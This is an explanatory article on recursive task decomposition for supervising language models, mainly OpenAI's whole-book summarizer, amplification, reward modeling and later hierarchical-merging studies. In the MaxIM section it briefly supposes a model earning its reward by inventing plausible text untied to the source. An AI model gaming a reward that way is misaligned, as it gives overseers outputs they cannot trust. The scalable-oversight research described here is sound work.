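# Recursive task decomposition with language models in practice

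## What does it mean to split a task recursively, and where do people come in?

Recursive task decomposition is a way of using a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write more of it) for work that is too long or too hard for a person to judge as a whole. A person or a program splits the work into smaller tasks, and keeps splitting any that are still too big. The model does the smallest tasks, then combines the answers level by level until it has completed the original task. Researchers adopted the method mainly to help people supervise models. Models learn from people who write good outputs for them to copy or who choose the better of two outputs, and both jobs require being able to tell good outputs from bad ones.

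Sometimes the only obstacle is time. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that OpenAI trained to summarize whole novels. Its labelers (people paid to write, compare or rate outputs for training or evaluation) needed over 12 hours on average to read a full book, and more than another hour to summarize it. One of the small tasks the project used instead took less than a fiftieth of that time. Wu and colleagues estimate that in the time labelers would need to produce 100,000 written examples and comparisons on the small tasks, they could have covered at most 2,000 books.

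Judging other work also takes expertise, and few people could say whether a summary of an entire sub-field of science is good. Developers can instead train a model on something easy to measure, such as how often the words of a summary relate to its topic, but the model then gets better at that measure and may not do what people wanted. Task decomposition is one method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge directly.

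### A small task tree

Task decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks whose answers help to do or to judge the whole. Each subtask should be simpler than the task it came from. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a report on ways of dealing with climate change, which gives a tree of four tasks:

| Task | Depth | Height | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a research report on climate change interventions | 0 | 2 | composition |
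| List the most promising interventions | 1 | 1 | composition |
| How effective is reducing food waste? | 2 | 0 | leaf |
| How can nations coordinate to avoid a tragedy of the commons? | 2 | 0 | leaf |

This structure is a task tree, with the whole task at the top. A leaf task is a subtask that isn't split further, and the model does it directly from the original material, such as the text of a novel. A composition task combines the answers to lower subtasks.

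Depth is a task's distance down from the top, and height is its distance up from the lowest leaf beneath it. Tasks at the same depth can have different heights. Suppose the report also needed a one-line definition of "intervention", which the model could write without help. That leaf would be at depth 1 and height 0, beside a composition task at depth 1 and height 1. Height matters more for reliability because it counts the layers of the model's writing between a task and the original material. Mistakes can grow as the outputs of lower subtasks become the inputs of higher ones, which is known as error accumulation.

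### Decompose and respond

Wu and colleagues set out the general procedure as a short function in pseudocode. It takes a task together with a list of subtasks already answered, each paired with its answer. The list starts empty. At every call the system chooses between two operations: to decompose, which means asking for the answer to one simpler task, or to respond, which means answering the task at hand with the help of whatever answers have come in. After a decomposition the function calls itself on the new subtask, adds the result to the parent task's list, and faces the same choice about the parent again. On the climate tree it runs like this:

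1. The report arrives with no answers attached. The system asks for a list of promising interventions.
2. The list task arrives, also bare. The system asks how effective it is to reduce food waste.
3. The food-waste question is small enough, and the model answers it.
4. The list task comes back with one answer attached. The system asks how nations can coordinate.
5. The model answers the coordination question.
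6. The list task comes back with two answers attached, and the model writes the list.
7. The report comes back with the list attached, and the model writes the report.

A real report would need far more than two leaves, but the process would work the same way. The system requests one subtask at a time so that later questions can depend on earlier answers. For example, if the food-waste answer depended on regulation, the next question could be about regulation.

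The model gets little information at each step. In the basic procedure, it answers the food-waste question without being told about the report the answer is for, and when it writes the report, it has the list but not the food-waste answer that the list is partly based on. Anything else a step needs must be included in the wording of the subtask or in the answers passed up to it.

### Who chooses the pieces, and what people check

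In a fixed decomposition, a program or a developer decides how to split the task, while in a learned decomposition a model does. The book project used a fixed rule: summarize a text if it is short enough, and otherwise cut it into chunks and summarize each one. The rule handled the splitting, so the model only had to learn to summarize. This works because a book is already a sequence of passages, but a rule about length would not have produced the question about food waste.

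A person and a model can also share the job of splitting a task. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) describe programs they built at Ought, a nonprofit research organization, to answer questions about scientific papers. A developer designed the steps and left the model an occasional choice. They note that the end user could also design the steps, or that a developer could supply a set of possible pieces for the model to pick from.

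However a task is split, the pieces give a supervisor more places to check the work. Outcome supervision evaluates only the final answer, while process supervision checks or rewards the steps that led to it. Reppert and colleagues argue for process supervision using the example of a long-range forecast, whose quality depends on its assumptions, evidence and reasoning. If people reward only the finished forecast, they may get one that looks systematic but is worse in the respects they cannot measure. Reppert and colleagues also cite work by Uesato and colleagues (2022) on math word problems, in which feedback on the steps made the reasoning more correct but required more labels.

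Checking visible steps is also only useful if the answer came from them. A model that writes out its reasoning and then its answer may not have needed the reasoning. Reppert and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement, in which a separate call to the model receives the written reasoning and nothing else that would let it solve the task. A task tree comes close to this, but a model writing the climate report can still ignore the list and draw on what it learned about the climate in training.

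### Where the idea came from

Most of this work builds on two proposals from late 2018. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification. A person breaks a question into useful subquestions, gives each to a copy of the model, and uses the replies to answer the original question. The model is then trained to produce that answer by itself in one step. With copies of the improved model, the person can answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The tree of subquestions serves only to make training data, and the finished model may solve the problem quite differently.

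Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy algorithmic tasks, with a hand-coded program in place of the person. In one, the model had to predict where an item ends up after many repetitions of a fixed shuffle, and the program split forty repetitions into twenty followed by another twenty. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of splitting, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of solved problems. But there was already a known way to split these tasks, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

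Recursive reward modeling splits up the work of judging a task's result, whereas amplification splits up the task itself. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from the reward model, which is trained on human feedback, usually comparisons, to predict which outputs people prefer. Its predictions then serve as the score in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The paper's example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Since the user would have to read each novel to score it, helper systems do jobs such as summarizing the plot, checking the grammar and tracing how the characters develop, and the user judges the novel with their help. People train the helpers in the same way, on these easier jobs.

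Leike and colleagues proposed a research direction but ran no experiments on it. The closest attempts on language that Wu and colleagues mention from before the book project were question-answering systems that split tasks only one level deep. Wu and colleagues consider their own method a version of both proposals. They see it as amplification with a fixed decomposition, or as recursive reward modeling if the lower summaries are meant to help a person judge the higher ones.

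### What people do in these systems

In amplification as first described, a person splits the question and combines the answers. The systems built since then mostly give both jobs to programs and models, and use people in other roles.

A labeler can write the summary or answer that a subtask calls for. Training a model to imitate these examples is called behavioral cloning. A labeler can instead compare two of the model's outputs and pick the better one. Comparing takes less work than writing, and the choices train the reward model.

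A developer, by contrast, debugs the steps. At Ought, the developer ran the whole program on papers for which people had already prepared correct answers (a gold standard), found a wrong result, looked through the recorded steps for the one that had failed, and fixed it. This requires someone to know the right answer, so the developer improves the program on familiar cases and hopes the fix carries over to new ones.

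People can also check claims. In factored verification, the checker splits a finished text into single claims and judges each one separately against the source to find hallucinations, which are statements the source does not support. A model can do much of this work, and people then check its verdicts.

Finally, someone has to judge the end result, and decomposition does not reduce that work. To evaluate its book summaries, OpenAI had two labelers read each of 40 whole books. Good marks on every small task would not have shown that the summaries were good, because combining answers is a separate skill. Reppert and colleagues cite a finding by Press and colleagues (2022) that a model gave wrong answers to around 40% of the questions whose sub-questions it had all answered correctly.

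### Two assumptions

All of these systems test the assumptions that the pieces of a task can be done separately and that a person can judge a piece without seeing the whole.

*AGISF Week 4*, a summary of one session of a 2023 course on AI safety, states the assumption about doing in strong terms, saying that small and mostly context-free contributions from workers who do not know the big picture can add up to the solution of a hard problem. The summary doubts this because some tasks, such as sorting a list, need steps in sequence. It also cites the 1999 online chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a large crowd of amateurs whom stronger players helped to coordinate. Neither point weakens the assumption much, since the decompose-and-respond procedure already runs in sequence and a crowd agreeing on a move is not a tree of subtasks. A task would count against the assumption if one of its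 steps needed something that nobody thought to pass along to it.

Christiano and colleagues hope that such cases can be worked around. A person asked for the largest risks in a hundred-page design document might think of sensible subquestions without reading all of it, and keep splitting them until each depends on an isolated fact. They add that the split need not be efficient. If ten copies of a model do only 10% better than one, the difference is still enough to learn from. That standard suits a method that trains over many rounds, but it is too low for a system that runs the tree once and gives the result to a reader.

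People who judge each step separately can miss errors carried over from earlier steps. Labelers on the book project rated each summary only against the text the model had received. At the higher levels that text was itself made up of summaries, so an accurate summary of a mistaken one could get a good rating. Factored evaluation may have the same problem, since each judge sees one step of an argument and someone combines the verdicts.

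Leike and colleagues also assume that judging work is easier than doing it. They concede that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where a judge must in effect work out the answer, unless the model also gives an explanation to assess. Small questions are often yes-or-no questions, so splitting a task very finely can produce leaves that are no easier to judge than to answer. Leike and colleagues also require the split to be exhaustive, because training may push any aspect of the work that nobody assesses in an arbitrary direction. One remedy they suggest is a second system that criticizes the proposed split and points out what it omits. The climate tree needs such a system, because both of its leaves could have flawless answers and a person checking either one would have no reason to notice that the tree contains no question about energy.

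## How was a model trained to summarize whole books from judgments of short passages?

Wu and colleagues built their summarizer on GPT-3, a family of OpenAI language models that could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, or roughly 1,500 words of English. The books in the training set, mostly novels, averaged more than 100,000 words. The model therefore couldn't read a whole book at once, so all of its training was on pieces.

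### One book in the tree

A program removes publishing details from the front and back of the book and cuts the rest into chunks of about 600 tokens (a page or two of print), at chapter boundaries and blank lines where possible. An average book yields about 200 chunks, and summarizing each one is a leaf task. The program then joins 10 to 13 neighboring summaries at a time for the model to summarize, which gives about 20 tasks at height 1. At higher levels it joins at most eight summaries at a time, so the 20 summaries make about three tasks at height 2, and a final task at height 3 produces the summary of the book. A few books need another level.

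| Height | Tasks in an average book | What the model summarizes | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 200 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| 1 | about 20 | 10 to 13 summaries | 192 tokens |
| 2 | about 3 | up to 8 summaries | 384 tokens |
| 3 | 1 | the height-2 summaries | 384 tokens |

Most steps shorten the text by a factor of five to ten. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the word counts at each level of OpenAI's online demo, which summarized *Romeo and Juliet*. The model turned the play's 25,433 words into 72 section summaries totaling 5,809 words, then into seven summaries totaling 692 words, and finally into one summary of 116 words. A typical 350-word section became an 80-word summary, and about ten of those became a 100-word summary. The demo keeps every level, so a reader can check a statement in the final summary by tracing it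 back to the lines of the play it came from.

A passage from the middle of a novel is hard to summarize without knowing who the characters are, so the program puts earlier summaries from the same depth of the tree before it, in order, as many as will fit. A leaf task uses about 600 tokens for the passage and reserves 128 for the answer, which leaves room for at least ten earlier summaries. Ten summaries cover about a twentieth of the book. By the middle of a long novel, the model's input outlines the recent plot but no longer covers the opening chapters. Wu and colleagues also tried supplying earlier passages from the book instead of summaries, but the results were worse because so little of the original text fit.

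Every task in the tree has the same format: earlier summaries, a separator, the text to summarize, and a closing cue for the summary. This holds whether the text comes from the book or from summaries the model wrote. Wu and colleagues first trained separate models for heights 0 and 1, but switched to a single model for all heights because it worked better.

### Examples, comparisons and a penalty for drift

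The training method came from an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which taught models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Labelers preferred the summaries of the smaller model trained on human feedback to the posters' own in 61% of comparisons. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%.

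For books, a task is first chosen from a tree of summarization tasks. If the task is above the leaves, the best model available writes all the summaries beneath it. A labeler then receives the same kind of input as the model and writes a summary for behavioral cloning. In later rounds, the labeler instead compares two summaries written by the model.

Labelers looked for coverage of the important points, accuracy and coherence. Higher in the tree, they could also reward summaries that described larger themes instead of listing events. They judged each summary relative to its own length, treating a 100-token summary as if its limit were 100 tokens. Without that rule, labelers might have favored longer summaries for containing more, and the model would have learned to write up to the length limit.

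To turn such choices into a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues fit scores so that the difference between two summaries' scores predicts which one a labeler will choose:

P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Labelers should be equally likely to choose either of two summaries with the same score, and should choose a summary that scores one point higher than the other about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible.

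The danger in the reinforcement learning that follows is that the model drifts toward text unlike anything labelers have judged, where the scores mean little. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the score:

reward = score − β × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training writes this exact summary, and p_old is the probability that the model trained by imitation would have written it. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalized. Wu and colleagues mostly used 0.02. At that setting, a summary that has become a million times as likely loses about 0.28 points, enough to cancel a lead that would win 57% of comparisons. The penalty was also meant to keep the writing varied, but it didn't fully succeed. At one stage the book model strongly favored summaries that began by saying that a character "reflects". Wu and colleagues responded by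 starting each round of reinforcement learning from the latest imitation-trained model instead of continuing from the previous round.

Each task in the tree was its own episode, meaning one attempt with one reward, and no reward passed between tasks. If the final summary of a mystery left out the decisive clue, the reward for the leaf summary that had dropped it did not change. But the model got direct feedback on each step, and nobody had to work out which of 200 leaves had caused a bad result.

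Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, address a problem that this arrangement avoids. Their model keeps updating one running summary, and an update's usefulness may only become clear much later. They reward each update using an estimate of how much information the summary preserves about everything read so far. This needs no human preference labels, but it replaces the reader's judgment with a measure the researchers chose.

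### Why training began with the first pages

A composition task needs decent summaries to combine, and early in the project the model couldn't write them. Wu and colleagues didn't want labelers to spend time on tasks built from very poor summaries, so they began with the first leaves, the 10 to 13 chunks at the start of each book. Once those summaries looked reasonable, they added the height-1 task that combines them, completing the first subtree. They trained on the full tree only later, by picking a depth at random and then a task at that depth.

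A second reason to start training at the bottom of the tree was that, above the leaves, the model's inputs are written by a model and change whenever that model changes. A newly trained model summarizing a whole book receives summaries in its own new style, though it was trained on summaries in an older model's style. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift and consider it most severe late in the book and high in the tree. They did not measure it systematically, but they generally found that more training on leaves also led to better-rated summaries at height 1. They moved to the next stage when the summaries seemed good enough, without a fixed test.

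Labelers usually worked through all the first leaves of a book in one sitting. This saved reading time, but they had then read the opening pages in full while the model had only summaries of them, so their judgments of these leaves were somewhat better informed than the design implies. Wu and colleagues consider this a mistake because it gave people a slightly different task from the model's. They also regret making the leaves so long. The reward model worked less well on them than on Reddit posts, and the researchers might have seen progress much sooner with shorter passages.

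### What the labels cost

The timings for leaf tasks show where the savings came from:

| Label on a leaf task | Reading | Writing or choosing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written summary | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| One comparison | 2.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| One comparison out of three on the same passage | 0.8 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

Judging a single pair of summaries takes only about 40% less time than writing one, because the labeler still has to read the passage. The project therefore had labelers compare three summaries of the same passage with one another, so that one reading served three comparisons. In practice, each comparison then took 1.8 minutes, less than a third of the time needed to write a summary.

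Across all heights, labelers generally took 10 to 15 minutes to write a summary or to make a set of three comparisons. A labeler needed roughly 13 hours for a whole book, which is 52 times as long as a 15-minute task and 120 times as long as a 6.5-minute leaf summary.

A comparison takes little effort to collect, but it indicates only which of two summaries is better, whereas a written example gives the model every word of a good one. Earlier results had left it unclear whether comparisons were worth collecting, because Stiennon and colleagues had compared reinforcement learning with imitation of Reddit users' own summaries, many of which were poor. Wu and colleagues ran a fairer test on the first leaves. The same trained labelers produced both kinds of data, and the models had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

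A model trained on 5,000 examples and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one that imitated 10,000 examples. At the measured speeds, the mixed set took about 690 hours of labelers' time and the examples alone about 1,080. A model trained on 10,000 of each did clearly better than one that imitated 20,000 examples. By then, performance had begun to level off with more examples, while more comparisons still improved it. The test covered only leaf tasks, so the figures may not hold for tasks higher in the tree, where the inputs are less reliable.

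### Forty new books

The final evaluation needed books that the model's training data did not cover. GPT-3 had been trained on a great deal of fiction and writing about fiction, and the summarizer drew on that material. When Wu and colleagues gave it a version of *Harry Potter* with many names replaced, it still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, a name absent from the altered text.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, because GPT-3's training data did not include them. The model still drew on what it had learned in training. When it summarized a prequel to *The Hunger Games*, it included characters from the original trilogy.

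Two labelers read each book, wrote a summary of it, and then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Reading and writing took each labeler 13 hours per book, or more than 1,000 hours in total, enough time for over 30,000 leaf comparisons. Wu and colleagues generated three summaries per book with each model by varying where the program cut the text. The placement of the cuts was arbitrary, but it changed the summaries considerably.

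The two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the models' summaries were better. Stiennon and colleagues had found similar agreement on summaries of Reddit posts, 77% between labelers and researchers and 73% among researchers. Reading a whole novel does not seem to have left people with very different ideas of a good summary. But the book summaries may have been easier to compare, because the models that wrote them varied widely in quality.

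Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and over 15% received a 5. With three summaries for each of 40 books, 5% is only about six summaries. Human-written summaries averaged about 6, according to OpenAI's announcement of the project, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). The model's average was far below that. Its full-book ratings were also well below its ratings for any of the smaller tasks, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final text.

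The best model had 175 billion parameters. At that size, reinforcement learning did much better than behavioral cloning, but with 6 billion parameters the advantage was smaller. Sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's writing, affected the cloned models' results. Wu and colleagues reported those results at whichever of three temperatures scored best on the 40 books, which if anything favored cloning. However, the reinforcement-learning models had trained on far more data, so the separate test on leaf tasks was necessary.

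Published samples illustrate the ratings. For *Dear Edward*, a novel about a boy who survives a plane crash, one reinforcement-learning summary got a 6. A cloned summary of the same book kept repeating that the boy was famous for surviving, and got a 1. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Wu and colleagues selected the first summary for its rating and drew the second at random. For another novel, *In an Instant*, the cloned summary got 2.5 and the reinforcement-learning summary got 2.

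The six nonfiction books in the set ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th of the 40 by rating. The model had trained mainly on stories, which Wu and colleagues chose because they expected them to be the hardest to summarize. The ranking suggests that stories are harder than nonfiction, though six books are little evidence.

### Two automatic tests

Wu and colleagues also used two existing benchmarks. BookSum compares book summaries with ones written by people. Its measures include ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning. NarrativeQA consists of questions about books and film scripts. A separate question-answering model answered them after reading only the summaries.

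| System | BookSum, ROUGE-1 | BookSum, BERTScore | NarrativeQA, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion parameters, first subtree | 43.19 | 0.178 | 21.55 |
| 175 billion parameters, full tree | 41.51 | 0.182 | 21.03 |
| 6 billion parameters, full tree | 36.79 | 0.125 | 17.01 |
| Strongest earlier system on each test | 39.46 | 0.060 | 32.0 |

The large models set a new record on BookSum. For this test, Wu and colleagues joined the summaries from the level just below the top, because the final summaries were much shorter than the reference summaries. They could not rule out that GPT-3 had seen some of the books in training, though the summary trees mostly followed the books' own structure.

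The NarrativeQA result was respectable for a system not trained to answer questions, but it was well short of the best. OpenAI amended its original claim after learning of earlier work with better scores. A bigger problem with the benchmark was that GPT-3 did about as well as the best published systems without any summary, presumably because it had memorized the books.

In a small experiment on the same questions, Wu and colleagues attached the question to every step, so that the model looked for the answer while it summarized. They judged 29 of 100 final outputs to contain a correct answer, against 10 of 100 for ordinary summaries. The model writes an ordinary summary without seeing the question, so it may drop a relevant detail at a leaf, and that detail is then missing from every level above. But attaching the question requires running the whole tree again for each new one.

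### Why the first subtree was enough

Readers rated summaries from the large model trained only on the first subtree about as highly as those from the large model trained on the full tree, and automatic tests gave similar results. The first subtree covers one of about 20 height-1 tasks, or the opening 6,000 to 8,000 tokens of a book. The people who trained that model had never judged a summary of anything longer, yet it could summarize the rest of the book and combine those summaries into one for the whole book.

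The similarity of the tasks explains much of this. The first subtree already includes both summarizing the book's text and summarizing summaries. A task at height 2 is much like one at height 1, except that each sentence in the input covers a longer stretch of the story. Leaves also make up about nine-tenths of the tasks in a typical tree, so most of the model's work is exactly the kind it trained on.

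The first height-1 task in a book has no earlier summaries at its own depth, so a model trained only on first subtrees had never combined summaries while using earlier ones as context. It had to generalize from its training on leaves to do this.

The first-subtree model matched the full-tree model, but this is also weaker evidence than it appears, because full-tree training went badly. Wu and colleagues could not determine why, and their last large model was worse than the one before it. Better training on the upper levels might have produced a model that beat the first-subtree model. Neither model's summaries came close to the human ones.

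Later research is mixed on whether training on easy problems helps with hard ones. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the answers of thousands of language models to estimate how hard the questions in six datasets were, then divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty. Models trained on one level improved most on the neighboring levels. They improved less on more distant levels, and sometimes did worse than before training. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning on easy problems did not carry over to harder ones, although models trained on hard problems could still solve easy ones.

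*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) comes closer to the book tree's situation. It tests models on longer versions of a procedure they have already learned, such as five-step plans after training on three-step plans. Every training method except plain imitation helped with these harder cases. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, these methods barely helped or made performance worse.

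Conditions were favorable for the book model because each higher level of the tree required it to summarize again, with input in a familiar format, and it had learned by reinforcement as well as imitation. The result supports having people supervise pieces small enough for them to judge when the larger task repeats the same operation. It gives much less reason to expect that a model trained on easy research questions could answer hard ones, because the hard ones may require different steps.

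### The tree without the training

Later models could summarize well without special training, and researchers kept the tree of summaries but dropped most of the rest of the method. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, describe the usual version, in which a program splits the text, an ordinary model summarizes each chunk when prompted, and the same model merges the summaries until one is left. Their chunks are 8,000 tokens long, over 13 times the size of OpenAI's, so there are fewer summaries to merge. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) uses the same procedure with chunks of about 2,000 tokens, and also uses an alternative in which the model revises a single summary as it reads.

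No labeler judges the intermediate summaries in these systems. OpenAI adopted the tree so that people could supervise the work, but its successors use it mainly to fit long texts into a model. Even that reason has weakened, because many models can now take in an entire novel at once. Checking the summary is still hard, though. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for finding hallucinations in summaries of long fiction, had to divide the reading much as OpenAI did. For 29 Chinese novels, one annotator summarized each passage of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens and two others corrected the result. A model then summarized stretches of up to about 100,000 tokens, using the human summaries as its reference.

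## Why were the whole-book summaries worse than their parts?

Wu and colleagues attributed the low ratings of whole-book summaries to errors that accumulated at every level of the tree. But labelers judged the smaller tasks only against the model's input, whereas readers of the 40 test books compared the final summary with the book itself. Part of the drop therefore comes from earlier errors that labelers couldn't see. A height-2 summary might have scored just as badly if its labeler had read the third of the book it covered.

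The labelers' most common complaint was that the model confused characters. It credited one character with another's actions, got relationships wrong, and sometimes gave the protagonist the name of a minor character or even of the book's author. Wu and colleagues blame this confusion on misread pronouns and long dialogues, and suspect that joining summaries end to end made it worse. Labelers also found that the model often missed what was important. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The best cloned-model summary of the memoir mentioned a woman named Laura who had breast cancer, without explaining why she was in the book.

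### Mistakes that became the source text

In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes it clear that the request is for a dance. The model had only a short passage and wrote that the request was for "her hand in marriage". Labelers at the next level would not see that passage, so they would judge a height-1 summary accurate if it repeated the marriage proposal and wrong if it mentioned a dance instead.

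Wu and colleagues would have preferred labelers to judge each summary against the whole stretch of the book it covered. Labelers could have used the lower summaries as an aid and checked the original wherever those were confusing or contradictory. A model that could answer questions about the text would have made this easier. The team chose the simpler rule of judging each summary against the lower summaries because its models couldn't take in enough text, and because the alternative would have complicated the software and made the labelers' work somewhat harder. They think the alternative might have reduced error accumulation, but left testing this to future work.

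*MaxIM* considers a model rewarded only for running summaries that help to predict a later answer. The paper argues that because this reward ignores the source text, the model could earn it by inventing plausible text that fits the answer. The *MaxIM* training method therefore adds a term, called recursive consistency, to keep the summary tied to what the model has read.

### What a short passage cannot show

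More of the chapter would have settled what "her hand" meant, but in a mystery, a detail from an early chapter may become important only at the end. The summaries that the program places before each passage don't help with this, because they cover only earlier parts of the book. The labelers' guidelines may even have made summaries more likely to leave out such details, since labelers generally penalized the inclusion of small details, and a clue often looks like one when it first appears.

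A theme can disappear even when every leaf summary is accurate. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds through slight hints across a book. Each hint is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the hints never reach the final step. They expect that a model choosing its own subtasks could recover some lost context, but they are not sure it would help in this case.

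Cutting a book by length also ignores how the story is organized. Labelers found that the model handled flashbacks and changes of scene badly, for example in *Transcendent Kingdom*, which is not told in chronological order. *Storyline Trees* (2026) instead describes a tree with themes and major plotlines at the top, narrower plotlines below them, and individual scenes at the bottom, so scenes from distant chapters can belong to the same branch. Searching this tree gave the best results on three sets of questions about long stories, but this may not carry over to summarization, where there is no question to guide the search.

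### Training on changing and confusing inputs

The upper levels were also harder to train. One possible reason was the auto-induced distributional shift described earlier, in which the lower summaries change whenever the model does.

Reinforcement learning on the full tree only partly solved this problem. In each episode, the model summarized several neighboring texts and then combined its new summaries, but an earlier model had already written everything further down the tree. Longer episodes covering more of the tree would have given the model inputs closer to those it would receive in use. But the same computing power would then have covered fewer trees, and the reward model would have had to score summaries less like those it was trained on.

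Poor inputs made the labels less reliable too. In composition tasks, labelers agreed with one another less when they rated the input summaries as less coherent. Wu and colleagues do not give the size of the effect, but the reward model's formula shows how it could weaken training. The formula puts two summaries' scores 1.39 points apart if 80% of labelers prefer one of them, but only 0.41 points apart if 60% do. The penalty for drift stays the same, so training pushes the model much less strongly toward the better summary.

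### The full-tree run that got worse

These difficulties might explain why training on the full tree brought no advantage, but not why the last 175-billion-parameter model was worse than the one before it, which had less full-tree data. Before the whole-book evaluation, the team had seen the problem in ratings on the smaller tasks and had committed to using the earlier model for its other results.

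Wu and colleagues list several possible causes. They had not tuned the training settings of their largest models much, because of the cost. They may also have moved up the tree too early, while the summaries labelers had to work from were still poor.

The model may also have trained on the wrong mix of tasks. Only about a third of its reinforcement-learning tasks were leaves, a far smaller share than in a typical tree. The best full-tree model did better than the best first-subtree model on higher tasks and worse on lower ones, which fits this explanation. But the failed model got lower ratings at every height, which makes the explanation less likely. It could still be right if the model got better at combining summaries but its worse leaf summaries hid the gain.

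The team first guessed that the imitation-trained model or the reward model had deteriorated. On the lower tasks, however, neither was significantly worse than its counterpart trained only on first subtrees. The reward model might still have misjudged the new summaries that appeared during reinforcement learning, but the team came to believe that something else in reinforcement learning was the main problem. They could not rule out a bug or random variation between runs.

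### Merging compared with a running summary

*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) examined what still went wrong when newer models summarized books without special training. It used 100 books published within the past year, averaging 190,000 tokens. GPT-4 summarized each book in two ways. One was hierarchical merging, the procedure from the OpenAI project. In the other, the model read the chunks in order and revised a single running summary, compressing it whenever it got too long. Chang and colleagues thought that merging might produce more confusing summaries, because a model summarizing a late chapter doesn't have the complete story so far.

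Four annotators with proofreading experience read the summaries but not the books. They marked anything confusing and wrote down the question it raised, such as who a "mysterious man" was. The researchers sorted the 1,193 marks into eight types of error. In a later check, annotators accepted 79.7% of other annotators' marks.

| What is wrong in the summary | Running summary, errors per 100 sentences | Merging, errors per 100 sentences |
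|---|---|---|
| A person, place or object lacks explanation | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| An event lacks key details | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| A reason or motive is missing | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| The story jumps in time or viewpoint | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| A detail does not matter to the plot | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| The wording is ambiguous or ungrammatical | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| The story contradicts itself | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| The same information appears twice | 2.12 | 1.18 |

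Merging produced fewer errors of every type except contradictions, where the two methods were almost equal. More than half of the errors in merged summaries were missing explanations, details or reasons. A merging step could easily cause these omissions by keeping an event from a lower-level summary and dropping the sentence that explained it.

Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to the harder instructions for a running summary, which require the model to choose at each update what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganize. The number of updates probably matters too. With chunks of 4,096 tokens, an average-length book has about 46 chunks, so a detail from the opening pages has to be kept through about 45 updates, compared with only a few levels of merging in a tree.

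A further test with Claude 2, an Anthropic model, fits both explanations. GPT-4 looked for the errors, and annotators accepted 78.2% of its marks, nearly the same share as for marks made by humans. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, 91.1% of sentences in the merged summaries were free of errors, compared with 78.6% in the running summaries. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, which split an average book into only three pieces, the merged summaries scored 90.3% and the running summaries 90.9%.

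Coherence did not determine which summaries people preferred. Annotators preferred the running summary's level of detail in 83% of pairs and the merged summary's in 11%. But overall, they preferred the merged summary in 54% of pairs and the running summary in 44%.

A summary can also be coherent but wrong, and the annotators could not have noticed this without reading the books. The researchers looked more closely at summaries of one novel, *A History of Burning*, and found factual errors from every system. GPT-4 described one character's parentage correctly in one place and incorrectly in another, the same kind of confusion about characters that OpenAI's labelers had reported earlier. *FABLES* (2024) later checked summaries against whole books for accuracy and omissions.

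### Returning parts of the book to the merging step

If errors grow because the merging steps receive only summaries, giving those steps some of the original text should help. Ou and Lapata tested this on 194 books published after 2022, using Meta's Llama 3.1 models from 2024. In their most successful version, a separate program picks important sentences from each chunk, and the merging step receives those sentences along with the summaries. In another version, it receives the sentences instead of the summaries.

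They measured the results in several ways. A score named PRISMA breaks the model's summary and an expert's summary into single facts, and measures how many facts in each the other supports. AlignScore measures agreement with the book. They also checked every claim in the summaries of one novel. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model:

| Method | PRISMA | AlignScore | Correct claims, one novel |
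|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the book, cut off at the model's limit | 35.2 | 57.9 | 60.0% |
| Plain merging | 42.2 | 57.8 | 59.1% |
| Merging summaries and book sentences | 45.6 | 58.5 | 72.7% |
| Merging book sentences only | 23.5 | 59.7 | 48.8% |

Adding sentences from the book to the summaries being merged gave a modest improvement on PRISMA and a larger one in the claim check, though a single novel is little evidence. Using only the sentences was much worse. Those summaries often dwelt on casual dialogue and descriptions of scenes, because each excerpt covered one event at length and left less room for others. In a test with the smaller 8-billion-parameter model, merging up to 32,000 tokens of excerpts at a time instead of 8,000 raised PRISMA from 23.3 to 27.9, still well below the 38.4 from merging summaries together with excerpts. So although lower summaries introduce errors, they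 are also needed to select and condense the story.

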